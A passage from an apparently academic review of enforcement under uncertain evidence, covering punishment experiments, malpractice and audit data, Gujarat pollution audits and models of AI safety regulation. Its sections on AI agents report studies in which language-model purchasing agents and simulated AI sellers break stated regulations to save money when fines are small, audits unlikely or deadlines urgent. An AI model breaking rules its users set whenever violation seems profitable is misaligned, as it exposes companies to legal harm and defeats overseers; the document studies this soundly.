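In the theft game a computer made the errors, whereas *Punishment Despite Reasonable Doubt* (Grechenig, Nicklisch and Thöni, 2010) let participants do the punishing, to test whether poor evidence would make them more cautious. In Bonn, 192 participants played a public goods game, a standard test of cooperation, in groups of four. In each of ten rounds, every player received 20 tokens and could put any number of them into a common pot. Each token in the pot paid 0.4 tokens to every member, so contributing helped the group but cost the contributor money. In most groups, players then saw a report of what each of the others had contributed and could spend one token to take three from another player. The reports were accurate 100, 90 or 50 per cent of the time, and the inaccurate ones showed a random number.

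Players punished more often when their information was worse, though more mildly each time, and many of the people they punished had contributed. When reports were 90 per cent accurate, groups did about as well as groups that could not punish, and at 50 per cent they did worse. Grechenig and colleagues conclude that where information is poor, the law should require strong proof, even if that means imposing no sanctions.

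The players in that game were punishing people who might have cheated them, but judges and auditors usually have no such grievance. Baumann and Friehe (2015), in *Proof Beyond a Reasonable Doubt*, therefore studied neutral judges, with 504 participants in groups of three. The first player could take points from the second, gaining 5 while the second lost 10 or 20. The third player saw a ball whose colour was weak or strong evidence of whether the first player had taken points, and could fine that player 10 or 20 points without losing any points.

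The judges imposed the fine in 64.8 per cent of cases after an incriminating ball and in 17.7 per cent after an exonerating one. They were more careful than the angry players in the public goods game, and better evidence changed their decisions. But they still fined some people on evidence of innocence. The rule of evidence in the court game would have forbidden these fines.

The size of the fine didn't affect how readily the judges imposed it. Andreoni's 1991 theory predicts instead that people want stronger evidence before they impose a heavier penalty. If real adjudicators behaved this way, a legislature that doubled the fine would also raise the missed-violation rate. The experiment is some evidence that they don't, but its fines were only €4 and €8, and an official might well hesitate before fining a company a billion euros.

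The judges' decisions produced a false-finding rate of 22.3 per cent and a missed-violation rate of 47.4 per cent. At these average rates and with a gain of 5 points, the smallest fine that deters is 5/0.303, or about 16.5 points, so a fine of 20 should deter but a fine of 10 should not. Yet Baumann and Friehe find that potential takers responded strongly to the chance of punishment and not to the size of the fine. The error rates differed between treatments, so this isn't a clean test of the formula, but it does count against Becker's idea that a larger fine can replace a higher chance of conviction.

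Of the 168 judges, 24 never punished anyone. Several explained afterwards that a fine could not change what the other player had already done, or that it made no difference to their own earnings. The same reasoning, which these judges reached on their own, makes an agency's threat to prosecute empty. Most judges punished anyway, which suggests that threats are often more credible than the theory of self-interested enforcers predicts.

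The experiment does not show what happens when violations are rare. Participants took points in 41.2 per cent of cases, and the judges expected an even higher share, so an incriminating ball was usually correct. The judges never had to decide a case like the tank example with 1 per cent violators, where a failed test is correct only about one time in eight. They also decided alone. Baumann and Friehe cite work by van Dijk and colleagues in which groups made fewer errors than individuals, so an agency's panel may do better than a single student.

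Errors may also affect whether people accept an enforcer. Nicklisch, Grechenig and Thöni (2016), in *Information-sensitive Leviathans*, let players move between groups with different systems of punishment. A central authority's popularity depended on how well players could observe each other's contributions and on whether the authority avoided punishing cooperators. Missed violations are harmful too. In a public goods game with uncertain enforcement, Sousa (2010) found that the option to punish did not promote cooperation when punishments seldom took effect.

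### Trusting a signal that is usually right

Huck and Müller tested Bagwell's claim about imperfectly observed commitments on 120 economics undergraduates in Berlin. The first mover chose between two actions. Before responding, the second mover saw a report of that choice, which was wrong 0, 1 or 10 per cent of the time. The students saw only the labels "left" and "right", but the payoffs had the same structure as those in the court game. Whatever the second mover did, the first mover earned 1.60 marks more by breaking the commitment. The second mover, like a court that wants its verdict to match the facts, lost 1.60 marks by choosing the response that suited the other action.

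The students played five rounds, with a new partner each time. When reports were wrong 1 per cent of the time, 13 of the 20 first movers kept the commitment in the first round and 19 did in the last. When reports were wrong 10 per cent of the time, the number rose from 7 to 14. Huck and Müller then ran a ten-round session with 22 more participants and the same 10 per cent error rate, and the number rose from 3 of 11 first movers to 9. Bagwell's equilibrium seemed plausible only when players were inexperienced and the error rate was noticeable.

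Oddly, commitment did not become more common when there was no error. Between 14 and 17 of the 20 first movers chose it in each round, and Huck and Müller think some students chose something else out of boredom.

Commitment survived because second movers believed the reports they saw. In Bagwell's equilibrium they ignore the report, but in the experiment they ignored only 16 of 212 reports that the first mover had kept the commitment. First movers learned that they would benefit from keeping it. A court that trusted its pressure tests in the same way would convict on every failed test, and violations could fall below the floor.

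However, the students had good reason to trust the reports, because compliance never became common enough to make a report of a broken commitment doubtful. At the end of the ten-round session, 2 of the 11 first movers were still breaking the commitment. With reports wrong 10 per cent of the time, a report of a broken commitment was then true about two times in three. In all the noisy sessions, only ten reports wrongly showed that a first mover had broken the commitment, and Huck and Müller say they had too few unfavourable reports to test the mixed equilibrium properly.

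The experiment supports the view that noise alone doesn't destroy commitment, but it can't show how a court would treat a failed test result that is probably false. A student who misjudged a partner lost 1.60 marks, while a judge may be deeply troubled by making a false finding. The judge also hears from lawyers whose job is to explain why the test might be wrong.

### Higher penalties, with inspectors who respond

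In *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, Rauhut (2009) tested Tsebelis's paradox with 196 participants in Leipzig. Half could steal from one another and half were inspectors. A thief gained 5 points and cost the victim 10, while an inspector paid 5 to check one person and received 10 for catching a theft. The penalty for a detected theft was 6 points in 15 rounds and 25 points in another 15. Some sessions began with the low penalty and others with the high one.

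With these payoffs, the higher penalty should in theory have cut inspections from 83 to 20 per cent and left theft at 50 per cent. Rauhut's 2006 conference slides estimate that it reduced theft by about 21 percentage points, and inspections by about 15 points instead of the predicted 63.

Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, attribute the result to the limits of human reasoning. Inspectors checked too seldom when the penalty was low and too often when it was high, and potential thieves adjusted to this. Perfectly strategic players would have behaved as Tsebelis predicted. In an analysis of learning, Rauhut also found that people adapt slowly in this game.

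Fifteen rounds may have been too few for participants to reach the outcome the theory predicts. They learned only what their own partners had done, whereas a firm can ask its trade association how often inspectors call, and an agency can review its own results. Firms and agencies would probably adjust faster than the students did, which would bring the outcome closer to the theory. But an agency's staff and budget may take years to change, and until then a higher fine could reduce violations much as it did in Leipzig. The inspections in this experiment were also free of error, since an inspector who checked a thief always caught her and honest players were never fined. The experiment therefore can't show how false findings would change inspectors' behaviour.

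*Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) compares fines for violators with bonuses for people who comply. Standard theory predicts that in this game fines reduce violations and bonuses increase them. This makes sense if the authority collects the fines, as in the model of Kolokoltsov and colleagues, and also pays the bonuses, because paying bonuses makes inspecting less worthwhile. In the experiment, fines did reduce violations.

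In a separate experiment on repeated dealings between employers and employees, Nosenzo and colleagues found that rewards and sanctions reduced shirking equally well when the employer could use them only after an inspection. Rewards worked better than sanctions when the employer didn't have to inspect first. A regulator normally needs a finding before it can penalise anyone, so the first result is more relevant.

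Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, studied the same game with AI models, training one to solve programming problems and another to decide when to flag its answers as wrong. Their equations reproduce the paradox that, in equilibrium, a larger penalty for the solver only reduces how often the auditor checks. Penalising the auditor for false alarms makes matters worse, because the auditor then checks less unless the solver misbehaves more. The researchers therefore kept changing the rewards during training, far more often than a legislature could revise its fines, and cut false answers on programming benchmarks by as much as 52 per cent.

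### AI agents that buy and sell for companies

In these experiments, students stand in for the managers who decide whether a firm complies. An AI agent that places a company's orders makes some of those decisions itself, so an experiment on such agents comes closer to testing the actual decision-makers.

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, had twelve language models each act as a company's purchasing assistant and choose one of five suppliers of toner cartridges. A state regulation concerned suppliers with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800, and the prompt told the agent to watch costs. Okamoto and colleagues varied the wording of the rule and the description of its enforcement, and ran each combination 25 times. Across all combinations, compliance ranged from 43.5 per cent for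 the worst model to 89.5 per cent for the best.

When the prompt said that the law "requires" certified suppliers and mentioned no penalty, ten of the twelve models complied every time. Some of them complied much less once the prompt added that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400. More models showed this drop when the prompt, instead of using the word "requires", said only that the state had enacted a regulation covering such purchases. The table shows the percentage of compliant choices for five of the models.

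| Model | "Requires", no fine | "Requires", small fine | Neutral wording, no fine | Neutral wording, small fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 100 | 93 | 93 | 40 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 100 | 100 | 81 | 50 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100 | 88 | 71 | 20 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100 | 100 | 60 | 8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 | 34 | 40 | 10 |

Each figure has a margin of error of about ten points, so the small drops could be due to chance, but the large ones are real. Okamoto and colleagues compare them with Gneezy and Rustichini's study of daycare centres, in which parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they saw the fine as a price for lateness.

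A simpler explanation, which the experiment doesn't rule out, is that the agents may have correctly calculated that violation was profitable, since the fine only equals the saving and an audit was unlikely. When a prompt mentions no fine, the penalty is unknown and could be large. When the prompt described a likely audit and a fine of $7,200, Gemini's compliance under the "requires" wording returned to 100 per cent, as Becker would have predicted.

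News of enforcement also had a large effect. Under the neutral wording with a small fine, telling the agent that another company had been fined raised Grok's compliance from 8 to 92 per cent and Gemini's from 12 to 80 per cent. News that another company had escaped an audit reliably reduced compliance in only two models. Publicising penalties might therefore be a cheap way to influence such agents, if the news appears in their prompts.

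A company that puts the rule in the prompt presumably means to comply, so if its agent then picks an uncertified supplier, the violation is a lapse. The lapse rates here are far higher than the few per cent in the tank example. An urgent deadline lowered compliance most, to 9 per cent or less for every model with the neutral wording and a small fine. Adding an instruction to obey all laws, whatever the user asked, brought only one model, Qwen 3.5 Flash, back to 100 per cent.

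The lapse rate depends heavily on which model the company uses. Okamoto and colleagues mostly tested models that anyone can download, along with two cheaper commercial ones. *Business Arena* (2026), a simulated marketplace, charged its AI sellers substantial fines when they traded without the required approvals. Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 incurred none. MiniMax M2.5 averaged 22.7 violations and $51,750 in fines, and DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 17.4 violations and $39,650. Since a firm can apparently have far fewer lapses by choosing a better model, a regulator might reasonably treat a poor choice as carelessness.

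Neither experiment included false findings, so they don't show whether an agent complies less when it might be fined even if it complies. Investigators might find evidence in the agents' written answers, which mentioned the regulation the agent went on to break in 96 per cent of the 6,743 violations that Okamoto and colleagues classified. If a company keeps these answers, investigators are less likely to miss violations. The adjudicator would still have to decide whether the agent's stated reasons count as the company's intent.

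## Field evidence from audited and inspected industries

Researchers can measure how often a court or auditor errs only if they have a second, more accurate judgement of the same cases. Few industries provide one. Medicine and pollution control are partial exceptions, because doctors can review another doctor's notes years later and engineers can measure emissions from the same chimney again.

### Malpractice claims that other doctors reviewed

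Studdert, Mello and colleagues (2006), in *Claims, Errors, and Compensation Payments in Medical Malpractice Litigation*, had physicians review 1,452 closed claims from five American insurers. The reviewers spent an average of 1.6 hours on each file and scored, from 1 to 6, how strongly it suggested that a medical error had caused the patient's injury. A score of 4 or more counted as an error.

By this measure, 889 claims involved an error and 515 involved an injury but no error. Patients received money in 145 of the 515 claims without an error (28 per cent) and received nothing in 236 of the 889 claims with one (27 per cent). If a payment counts as a finding of violation, α is 0.28 and β is 0.27.

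The table breaks these rates down. Its last column applies the unrounded rates to the running example, where violating gains a firm 10.

| Claims | α | β | Minimum sanction that deters |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.28 | 0.27 | 22 |
| Resolved out of court | 0.34 | 0.23 | 23 |
| Decided at trial | 0.09 | 0.57 | 30 |
| Reviewers most certain | 0.19 | 0.16 | 15 |

With error rates this high, the sanction of 40 in the example would still be large enough to deter violations, but compliant firms would lose about 11 of their profit of 15 to false findings.

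At trial, patients seldom won when there had been no medical error, and they lost more than half the time when there had been one. This closely resembles the strict standard of proof in the theory. But only 15 per cent of claims ended in a verdict, and those were the ones the parties had failed to settle, so juries might treat ordinary claims differently.

The reviewers made mistakes too. When a second reviewer read the same file, the two agreed fairly well about surgery and much less well about missed diagnoses. Cases where the reviewer was wrong and the insurer right are counted as errors by the insurer, which makes α and β look too high. The last row of the table reduces this problem by using only the files with the lowest and highest scores. The reviewers could also see how each claim had ended. They were told to ignore this, but it may have nudged them towards agreeing with the outcome,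 which would make α and β look too low. In earlier studies, most of them smaller or narrower, estimates of the share of meritless claims that were paid range from 16 to 59 per cent, so 0.28 is a rough figure.

Smaller payments for claims without an error reduce the effect of false findings. Successful claims brought $313,205 on average when there had been no error and $521,560 when there had been one. Averaged over all claims, paid and unpaid, the figures are about $88,000 and $383,000. Settlements may informally follow Siegel and Strulovici's recommendation for criminal sentences, which is to penalise less where the evidence is weaker. Defence costs, however, were slightly higher for claims without an error ($55,000, against $51,000), and the insurer bears them even when the doctor wins.

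These rates describe only injuries that became claims. Earlier research cited by Studdert and colleagues found that the great majority of patients injured through negligence never sue. If, hypothetically, one in ten did, a negligent injury would lead to a payment about 7 per cent of the time, rather than 73 per cent. Changing how courts weigh evidence would do little about the injuries that never lead to a claim. Careful doctors also face few claims, which illustrates Lando and Mungan's point that courts judge only the cases that reach them.

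### Audits without enough evidence

Financial auditors are a kind of adjudicator because they decide whether a company's accounts follow the rules. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects a sample of their work each year. A Part I.A finding, the most serious category, means that the auditor signed off on the accounts or the company's financial controls without enough evidence.

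The PCAOB (2026) put three of the 64 Deloitte audits it reviewed in 2025 in this category. Thomson Reuters' *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* gives a combined rate of 8 per cent for the four largest firms, down from 20 per cent in 2024 and 26 per cent in 2023. The next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had rates of 34 and 33 per cent. The PCAOB chooses most of the audits it reviews because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

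An auditor who skips work may still be right about the accounts, so a deficient audit doesn't necessarily mean a missed violation. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit industry, reports in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* that only one of the 312 audits reviewed in 2025 led a company to correct its published accounts. That is reassuring up to a point, but a company corrects its accounts only after someone finds the mistake, and an auditor who gathered too little evidence is less likely to find it.

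The fall from 20 to 8 per cent may mean that auditors improved or that inspectors became more lenient. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) favours the second explanation. If the earlier trend had continued, the rate would have been 14 to 17 per cent, and chance alone would produce so large a fall about once in 14,000 times. Over the same period, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, had replaced most of the PCAOB's board and cut its budget. The PCAOB had published a staff study to explain the previous year's smaller improvement but offered none for this one. The post concedes that its argument is speculative, because the law keeps most of the inspection process secret. By contrast, the share of inspected audits with at least one finding rose from 34 to 35 per cent in an international survey, according to Accounting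 Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* (2026). The survey covers different firms and defines a finding more broadly, so it can't show which explanation is right.

### Who pays the auditor

The best field evidence on auditors' incentives comes from an experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Since 1996, a court-ordered scheme had required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who was supposed to visit three times a year, measure air and water pollution, and send a report to the plant and the regulator.

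Under the rules, an auditor who filed false reports could lose the right to practise, but plants could still shop around for a lenient one. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, cost about 40,000, so some auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements. The regulator thought the reports were unreliable and barely looked at them, much like a court that stops convicting on failed tests.

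The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. About half stayed under the old system. For the rest, Duflo and colleagues changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund, so that the plant had no hold over the fee.
- They sent engineers to repeat a random 20 per cent of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning. They called these visits back-checks.
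- In the second year, they tied pay to accuracy. The more accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Towards the end, engineers also made back-checks at plants under the old system, without telling the auditors that this could happen. This let Duflo and colleagues compare auditors' reports with engineers' measurements under both systems.

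Under the old system, auditors reported 73 per cent of readings for airborne particles as between 75 and 100 per cent of the legal limit. The engineers found only 19 per cent in that range and 59 per cent above the limit. If plants had been aiming just below the limit, the engineers' readings would have bunched there too, so the auditors had apparently invented numbers that showed compliance but weren't low enough to arouse suspicion.

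The next table covers all pollutants. Its last row is an estimate from the other two rows, on the assumption that auditors never reported a compliant reading as a violation. If they sometimes did, they missed more violations than the estimate shows.

| Share of readings | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Within the limit, according to engineers | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Within the limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
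| Violations that auditors missed, at least | 65% | 14% |

If auditors miss 65 per cent of violations, the sanction must be almost three times a plant's gain from polluting to deter it, even with no false findings. If they miss 14 per cent, a sanction about a sixth larger than the gain is enough. The 14 per cent figure is probably optimistic. Pollution varies from day to day, so honest auditors must sometimes have recorded a violation where the engineers later found none, and these readings offset missed violations in the totals.

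Many audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the same firms reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement didn't come from recruiting more honest auditors. Duflo and colleagues couldn't test the four changes separately, but reported pollution at the reformed plants jumped at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began. This suggests the bonus had an effect separate from the other changes.

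About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured pollution at plants in both groups. Pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the reformed system, mostly because of cleaner water. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system account for part of the gap, which shrinks to 0.11 standard deviations when the top one per cent of readings are capped.

The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Almost all the improvement came from the worst polluters, probably because the regulator rarely imposed severe penalties for small violations. It threatened to close a plant or had its electricity cut off in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where a reading was between 1 and 1.5 times the limit, and in more than 70 per cent of cases where it was over ten times the limit. A plant slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest report. Calfee and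 Craswell's theory predicts this result, since it bases a firm's incentive to comply on how much a little more care reduces the expected penalty.

In the experiment, pollution fell when fewer violations went unreported, even though the penalties stayed the same, as the deterrence condition implies. Tsebelis's advice to change the enforcer's payoffs rather than the fine also worked, at least for two years. Duflo and colleagues warn that the engineers might eventually collude with the auditors. They estimate, very tentatively, that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300. They also knew of no market for outside audits in which the audited party didn't hire the auditor, which matters for AI laws that rely on outside audits.

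### Why counting violations misleads

The engineers in Gujarat measured pollution whether or not an auditor had reported it. Most field studies have data only on the violations that an enforcer recorded, and the number recorded depends on how hard the enforcer looked.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 firms violate, and inspectors visit a random 20 per cent of all firms, with the usual error rates of α = 0.05 and β = 0.30. They record about 23 violations, 14 real and 9 false. The next year they visit 40 per cent of firms, and the extra inspections reduce the number of violators to 60. They now record about 36 violations, more than half of them false. The official count has risen by more than half even though actual violations have fallen by 40 per cent.

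Inspectors also choose which sites to visit. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* describes a US federal programme that sends safety inspectors to workplaces with two to four times the average injury rate. Simply comparing these workplaces with uninspected ones would make inspections appear to cause injuries. The trial avoids this by partly randomizing which workplaces are inspected. Gray and Shadbegian (2005), in *When and Why Do Plants Comply?*, faced the same problem with American paper mills in the 1980s. After accounting for the regulator's tendency to target violators, they found that enforcement improved compliance. Mills owned by larger firms responded less to inspections and more to other enforcement actions, so inspections alone may not be enough to change a large firm's behaviour.

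In *Understanding Corporate Criminal Careers*, Kluin, Schell-Busey and colleagues (2026) reviewed 33 studies that followed companies over time. They note that estimates of the share of companies that ever break the law depend on whether researchers use criminal, civil or administrative records.

### Inspections at random

Researchers can avoid this problem by measuring the harm that a rule is meant to prevent. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 Californian workplaces that safety inspectors had picked at random with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not picked. In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) reported that the inspected workplaces had 9 per cent fewer injuries and 26 per cent lower workers' compensation costs.

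This is strong evidence that inspections make workplaces safer, but weaker evidence that threats do. Both groups had faced the same chance of a random inspection, so the comparison measures only what a visit adds to whatever safety that chance had already produced. Some of this effect may come from fear of a second visit, but an inspector can also point out a missing guard rail that the manager had never noticed. In the theory's terms, the visit would then prevent lapses, and it would help even if nobody paid a fine.

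The study also tests the prediction that enforcement drives lawful firms out of business. Levine and his co-authors found no effect on employment, wages, sales or credit ratings, and no sign that inspected firms were less likely to survive. Any false findings by inspectors apparently did not push lawful firms' operating costs close to the point where they would shut down. The result could be different under a regime with much larger fines or less obvious violations. A safety regulator for new technology would mostly have to assess things that are harder to judge than a missing guard rail.

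### Fines and neighbouring plants

A fine may prevent more violations at other firms combined than at the firm that pays it. In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, a study of American water pollution, Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that one additional fine cut the statewide violation rate by about two-thirds in the following year. The effect on other plants was almost as strong as on the fined plant.

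There were few violations to begin with, so the two-thirds cut was small in absolute terms. In a later paper, Shimshack and Ward write that about 98 per cent of plants had met their limits on suspended solids. If 2 per cent of plants violate, a two-thirds cut brings the rate down to about 0.7 per cent.

The neighbours' response makes sense if plants are unsure what kind of regulator they face, as in Lukyanov's model of audits, because a fine shows that the regulator can act. Some of the AI purchasing agents that Okamoto and colleagues tested responded similarly to news that another company had been fined.

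Regulators don't impose fines at random, though. A state that fines one plant may also be getting tougher in other ways that year, and those changes could account for some of the effect. A tenth fine might not have as much effect as the first, since by then every plant would know what to expect. The study also doesn't test Tsebelis's paradox, which concerns a change in the size of fines rather than how often regulators impose them.

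The later paper found that enforcement also led plants to pollute less than the law allowed. An earlier study that it cites had found paper mills discharging about half the permitted amount of one common pollutant. Discharges vary at random, so a plant that aims exactly at its limit will exceed it about half the time, and a plant that fears fines leaves a margin. The extra-thick tank in the theory of vague standards is a similar precaution, except that here the margin keeps pollution out of the river. Violations are therefore partly a choice, because a plant can't control each day's discharge but can decide how large a margin to leave.

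### Reviews of corporate crime

The studies above are among the better ones, and the wider literature offers weaker evidence of deterrence. Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014), in *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, searched for every quantitative study of how laws, inspections and penalties affect offending by companies and their managers. They calculated 25 average effects, grouped by type of enforcement and type of study. Sixteen were in the direction of deterrence, but only four were statistically significant and none was strong.

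Punitive sanctions such as fines showed no consistent effect at any level. For inspections and other regulatory policies aimed at companies, the results depended on the study method. Eight studies that compared two groups showed a clear deterrent effect on average. Eighteen others, which correlated the amount of regulation with the amount of offending, showed a slight increase in offending that could easily be due to chance.

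Simpson and colleagues suggest that heavy regulation may provoke some firms into defiance, though they call this conjecture. A more ordinary explanation is detection. Inspectors record more violations where they visit more often, so a study that correlates visits with recorded violations will mix this effect with deterrence. The two effects could roughly cancel out even if inspections worked well.

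Combining several kinds of enforcement reduced offending by a small but fairly consistent amount. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) therefore favours a mix of strategies. But it also found that studies with weaker designs tended to report stronger deterrence, so better studies might find an even smaller effect.

Fines may still deter companies, and the water pollution study suggests why other studies could miss the effect. If a fine affects neighbouring plants almost as much as the plant that pays it, a study that compares fined and unfined plants in the same state will find little difference, because both groups have improved. Shimshack and Ward think that earlier studies seriously underestimated the effect of fines for this reason. Simpson and colleagues' averages also include five studies of whole states or regions, which shouldn't have this problem. Those showed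 no effect of punitive sanctions either, but five studies are too few to conclude much from.

Averages may also hide large differences between firms. Kluin and colleagues find that many companies offend occasionally, some offend repeatedly, and others have no recorded offences. We would expect occasional violations from firms that try to comply but sometimes lapse. Repeat offenders may have decided that violating is profitable, or they may be bad at following the rules. A larger fine is a sensible response to firms that violate for profit, but those that struggle to follow the rules may need an inspector to explain what is wrong. Regulators can seldom tell the two apart from enforcement records alone.

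## Formal models of AI safety enforcement

AI safety regulation is too new to have produced field studies like these, so research on how to enforce it relies mostly on formal models. The models apply the logic of deterrence and add features of the AI industry, such as products that pass through several companies and races between developers. Most leave out at least one kind of error that matters in the older deterrence theory.

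### Paying private regulators

In 2019 Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield proposed *regulatory markets* for AI. The government would set safety targets and license private regulators, and every AI company would have to hire one of them to show that it meets the targets. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) ask how the government should pay these regulators.

In their model, the private regulator moves first. It can spend 1 on good tools and staff, which give it a 60 per cent chance of detecting an unsafe company, or spend nothing and detect none. Companies see this choice, then race in pairs to bring a new AI capability to market. A company that skips safety work is faster but risks a disaster that destroys its prize. If the regulator catches an unsafe company, that company has to slow down to half the speed of a safe one.

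Suppose skipping safety makes a company 1.5 times as fast. If the risk of disaster is above one third, the companies would do better overall if they were all safe. But companies that copy their more successful rivals end up safe without regulation only when the risk is above 78 per cent. Bova and colleagues call the range between these two thresholds the dilemma zone, and their main example has a risk of 60 per cent.

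The model has two ways of paying regulators. A *bounty* pays a regulator only for catching an unsafe company. A *vigilant* incentive pays every regulator, but the government takes the money back from any regulator that missed an unsafe company. The table shows a regulator's profit under each scheme when the payment is 1.2.

| What companies do | Bounty, good regulator | Bounty, idle regulator | Vigilant pay, good regulator | Vigilant pay, idle regulator |
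|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work safely only under a good regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always work safely | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Never work safely | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |

Under bounties, a good regulator deters companies from working unsafely and then has no violations to catch, so it stops investing. The enforcer in the inspection game has a similar problem but could solve it by committing to inspect. The private regulator can commit, since companies see its investment, but a bounty pays it nothing for preventing a violation. Vigilant pay does reward prevention. Companies work unsafely under an idle regulator, which then loses its payment, while a good regulator keeps the 1.2 and makes a small profit. The payment only has to exceed the extra cost of doing the job well, which is 1 here.

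The second row shows why vigilant pay doesn't always work. If companies become safe out of habit, a regulator earns more by going idle, and unsafe work can eventually return. The third row shows why recovery is then slow. When every company is unsafe, a payment of 1.2 is too small to make good tools worthwhile. A much larger payment would be enough, but it would also keep regulators strict where the risks are low and society would gain from faster development.

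The success of the reformed pollution audits in Gujarat, which combined a similar pay scheme with other changes, is some support for vigilant pay.

When the risk of disaster is 60 per cent, the model's payoffs imply that detecting about 40 per cent of unsafe companies is enough to make safety the winning strategy. Bova and colleagues find that a detection rate of about 60 per cent best matches companies' choices to society's interests across the whole range of risks. Above that rate, companies take precautions that society would be better off without.

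These figures depend on the penalty. With the same payoffs, the best detection rate is about 45 per cent if a caught company has to leave the race, and 73 per cent if it only has to slow to the speed of a safe company. Bova and colleagues doubt that governments could exclude a large company, and point out that Microsoft still operates in the markets where it faced antitrust action.

A detection rate of 60 per cent may be hard to reach. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a data protection audit in which the auditor checks 8 of 20 controls and has an 80 per cent chance of noticing a fault in a control it checks. One audit has a 32 per cent chance of catching a given fault, and three annual audits have a 69 per cent chance. If audits of AI developers were similar, the chance of detection would not pass 60 per cent until the third year, when the race might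 already be over.

Vigilant pay also requires the government to discover what its regulators missed, which it always does in the model. If it discovered only half of these failures, the payment would have to exceed 2 instead of 1. At a payment of 1.2, the government would have to discover more than 83 per cent. A government that could detect unsafe AI this reliably might not need private regulators, unless it learns of most failures only after an accident.

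Another problem is that nobody in the model wrongly finds a violation. Bova and colleagues warn that regulators might invent violations to collect bounties. Vigilant pay creates a related risk because it penalises only missed violations, so a regulator could protect its income by declaring every company unsafe. If companies could choose their regulator, they would avoid one that did this, but they would also be drawn to lenient ones.

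Later models by Bova and Han's group add more people who watch the regulators. In *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024), regulation can work if it isn't too expensive. *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) adds journalists and other commentators who can expose a regulator that isn't doing its job, and finds that for regulation to work, users must also base their trust in developers on how effective the regulators are. Similarly, in *Coordinated incentives in AI-generated misinformation governance* (2026), government regulators tend to stop acting as enforcement gets more expensive, and act more when failure would hurt their reputation.

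### Weak rules on downstream companies

Many AI products pass through at least two companies. A developer builds a general-purpose model, and a specialist adapts it to a use such as medical screening. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) shows that a weak safety rule that applies only to the specialist can make the final product less safe.

The regulator first announces a minimum safety level for one or both companies. The developer then decides how much safety to build in, and the specialist decides how much to add. The two companies share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the finished product. In the simplest example, revenue equals the final safety level, the companies split it equally, and each pays the square of the safety it adds.

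Without regulation, each company adds 0.25, so the product reaches 0.50. Each receives 0.25 in revenue, pays 0.0625 and makes a profit of 0.1875.

If the regulator bars the specialist from selling any product with safety below 0.49, the product's safety falls from 0.50 to 0.49. The developer can now leave all the safety work to the specialist, which has to reach 0.49 to sell anything. The developer gets 0.245 for no effort. The specialist also gets 0.245 but spends 0.240 of it on safety, so it only just stays in business.

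With an equal split, the fall can be larger, up to a quarter of the original safety, because any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 lowers safety to that minimum. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this kind, some weak rule lowers safety however the companies divide the revenue, as long as each gets a share. They also simulated nearly 50,000 games in which companies invest in performance as well as safety. Rules also lowered safety in these games when the minimum was just below the unregulated level and fell mainly on the specialist.

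Rules that cover both companies can work much better. If the developer must reach a safety level of 0.5 and the finished product must reach 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. The companies could not have reached this outcome without the rules, because once the developer had reached 0.5, the specialist would have earned more by stopping at 0.75. The rules make each company's promise credible to the other, which may be one reason some AI companies ask for regulation.

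Laufer and colleagues treat the minimum as a limit that no company can break. Suppose instead that the specialist can break it and faces a sanction, with the usual error rates of α = 0.05 and β = 0.30. If the developer has done nothing, the specialist saves 0.058 by stopping at 0.25 instead of 0.49, so only a sanction above 0.089 would deter the violation. But a compliant specialist makes only 0.005, and with a sanction above 0.098, its expected losses from false findings would exceed that profit. If α were 0.06, no sanction would both deter the violation and let a compliant specialist stay in business.

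The developer would lose revenue if the specialist cheated or closed, so it has a reason to help the specialist comply. With a sanction of 0.05, the developer would add about 0.06 of safety itself, just enough to make compliance worthwhile for the specialist. The product's safety level would still end up at 0.49. Weaker enforcement therefore moves some of the safety work back to the developer without necessarily making the product safer.

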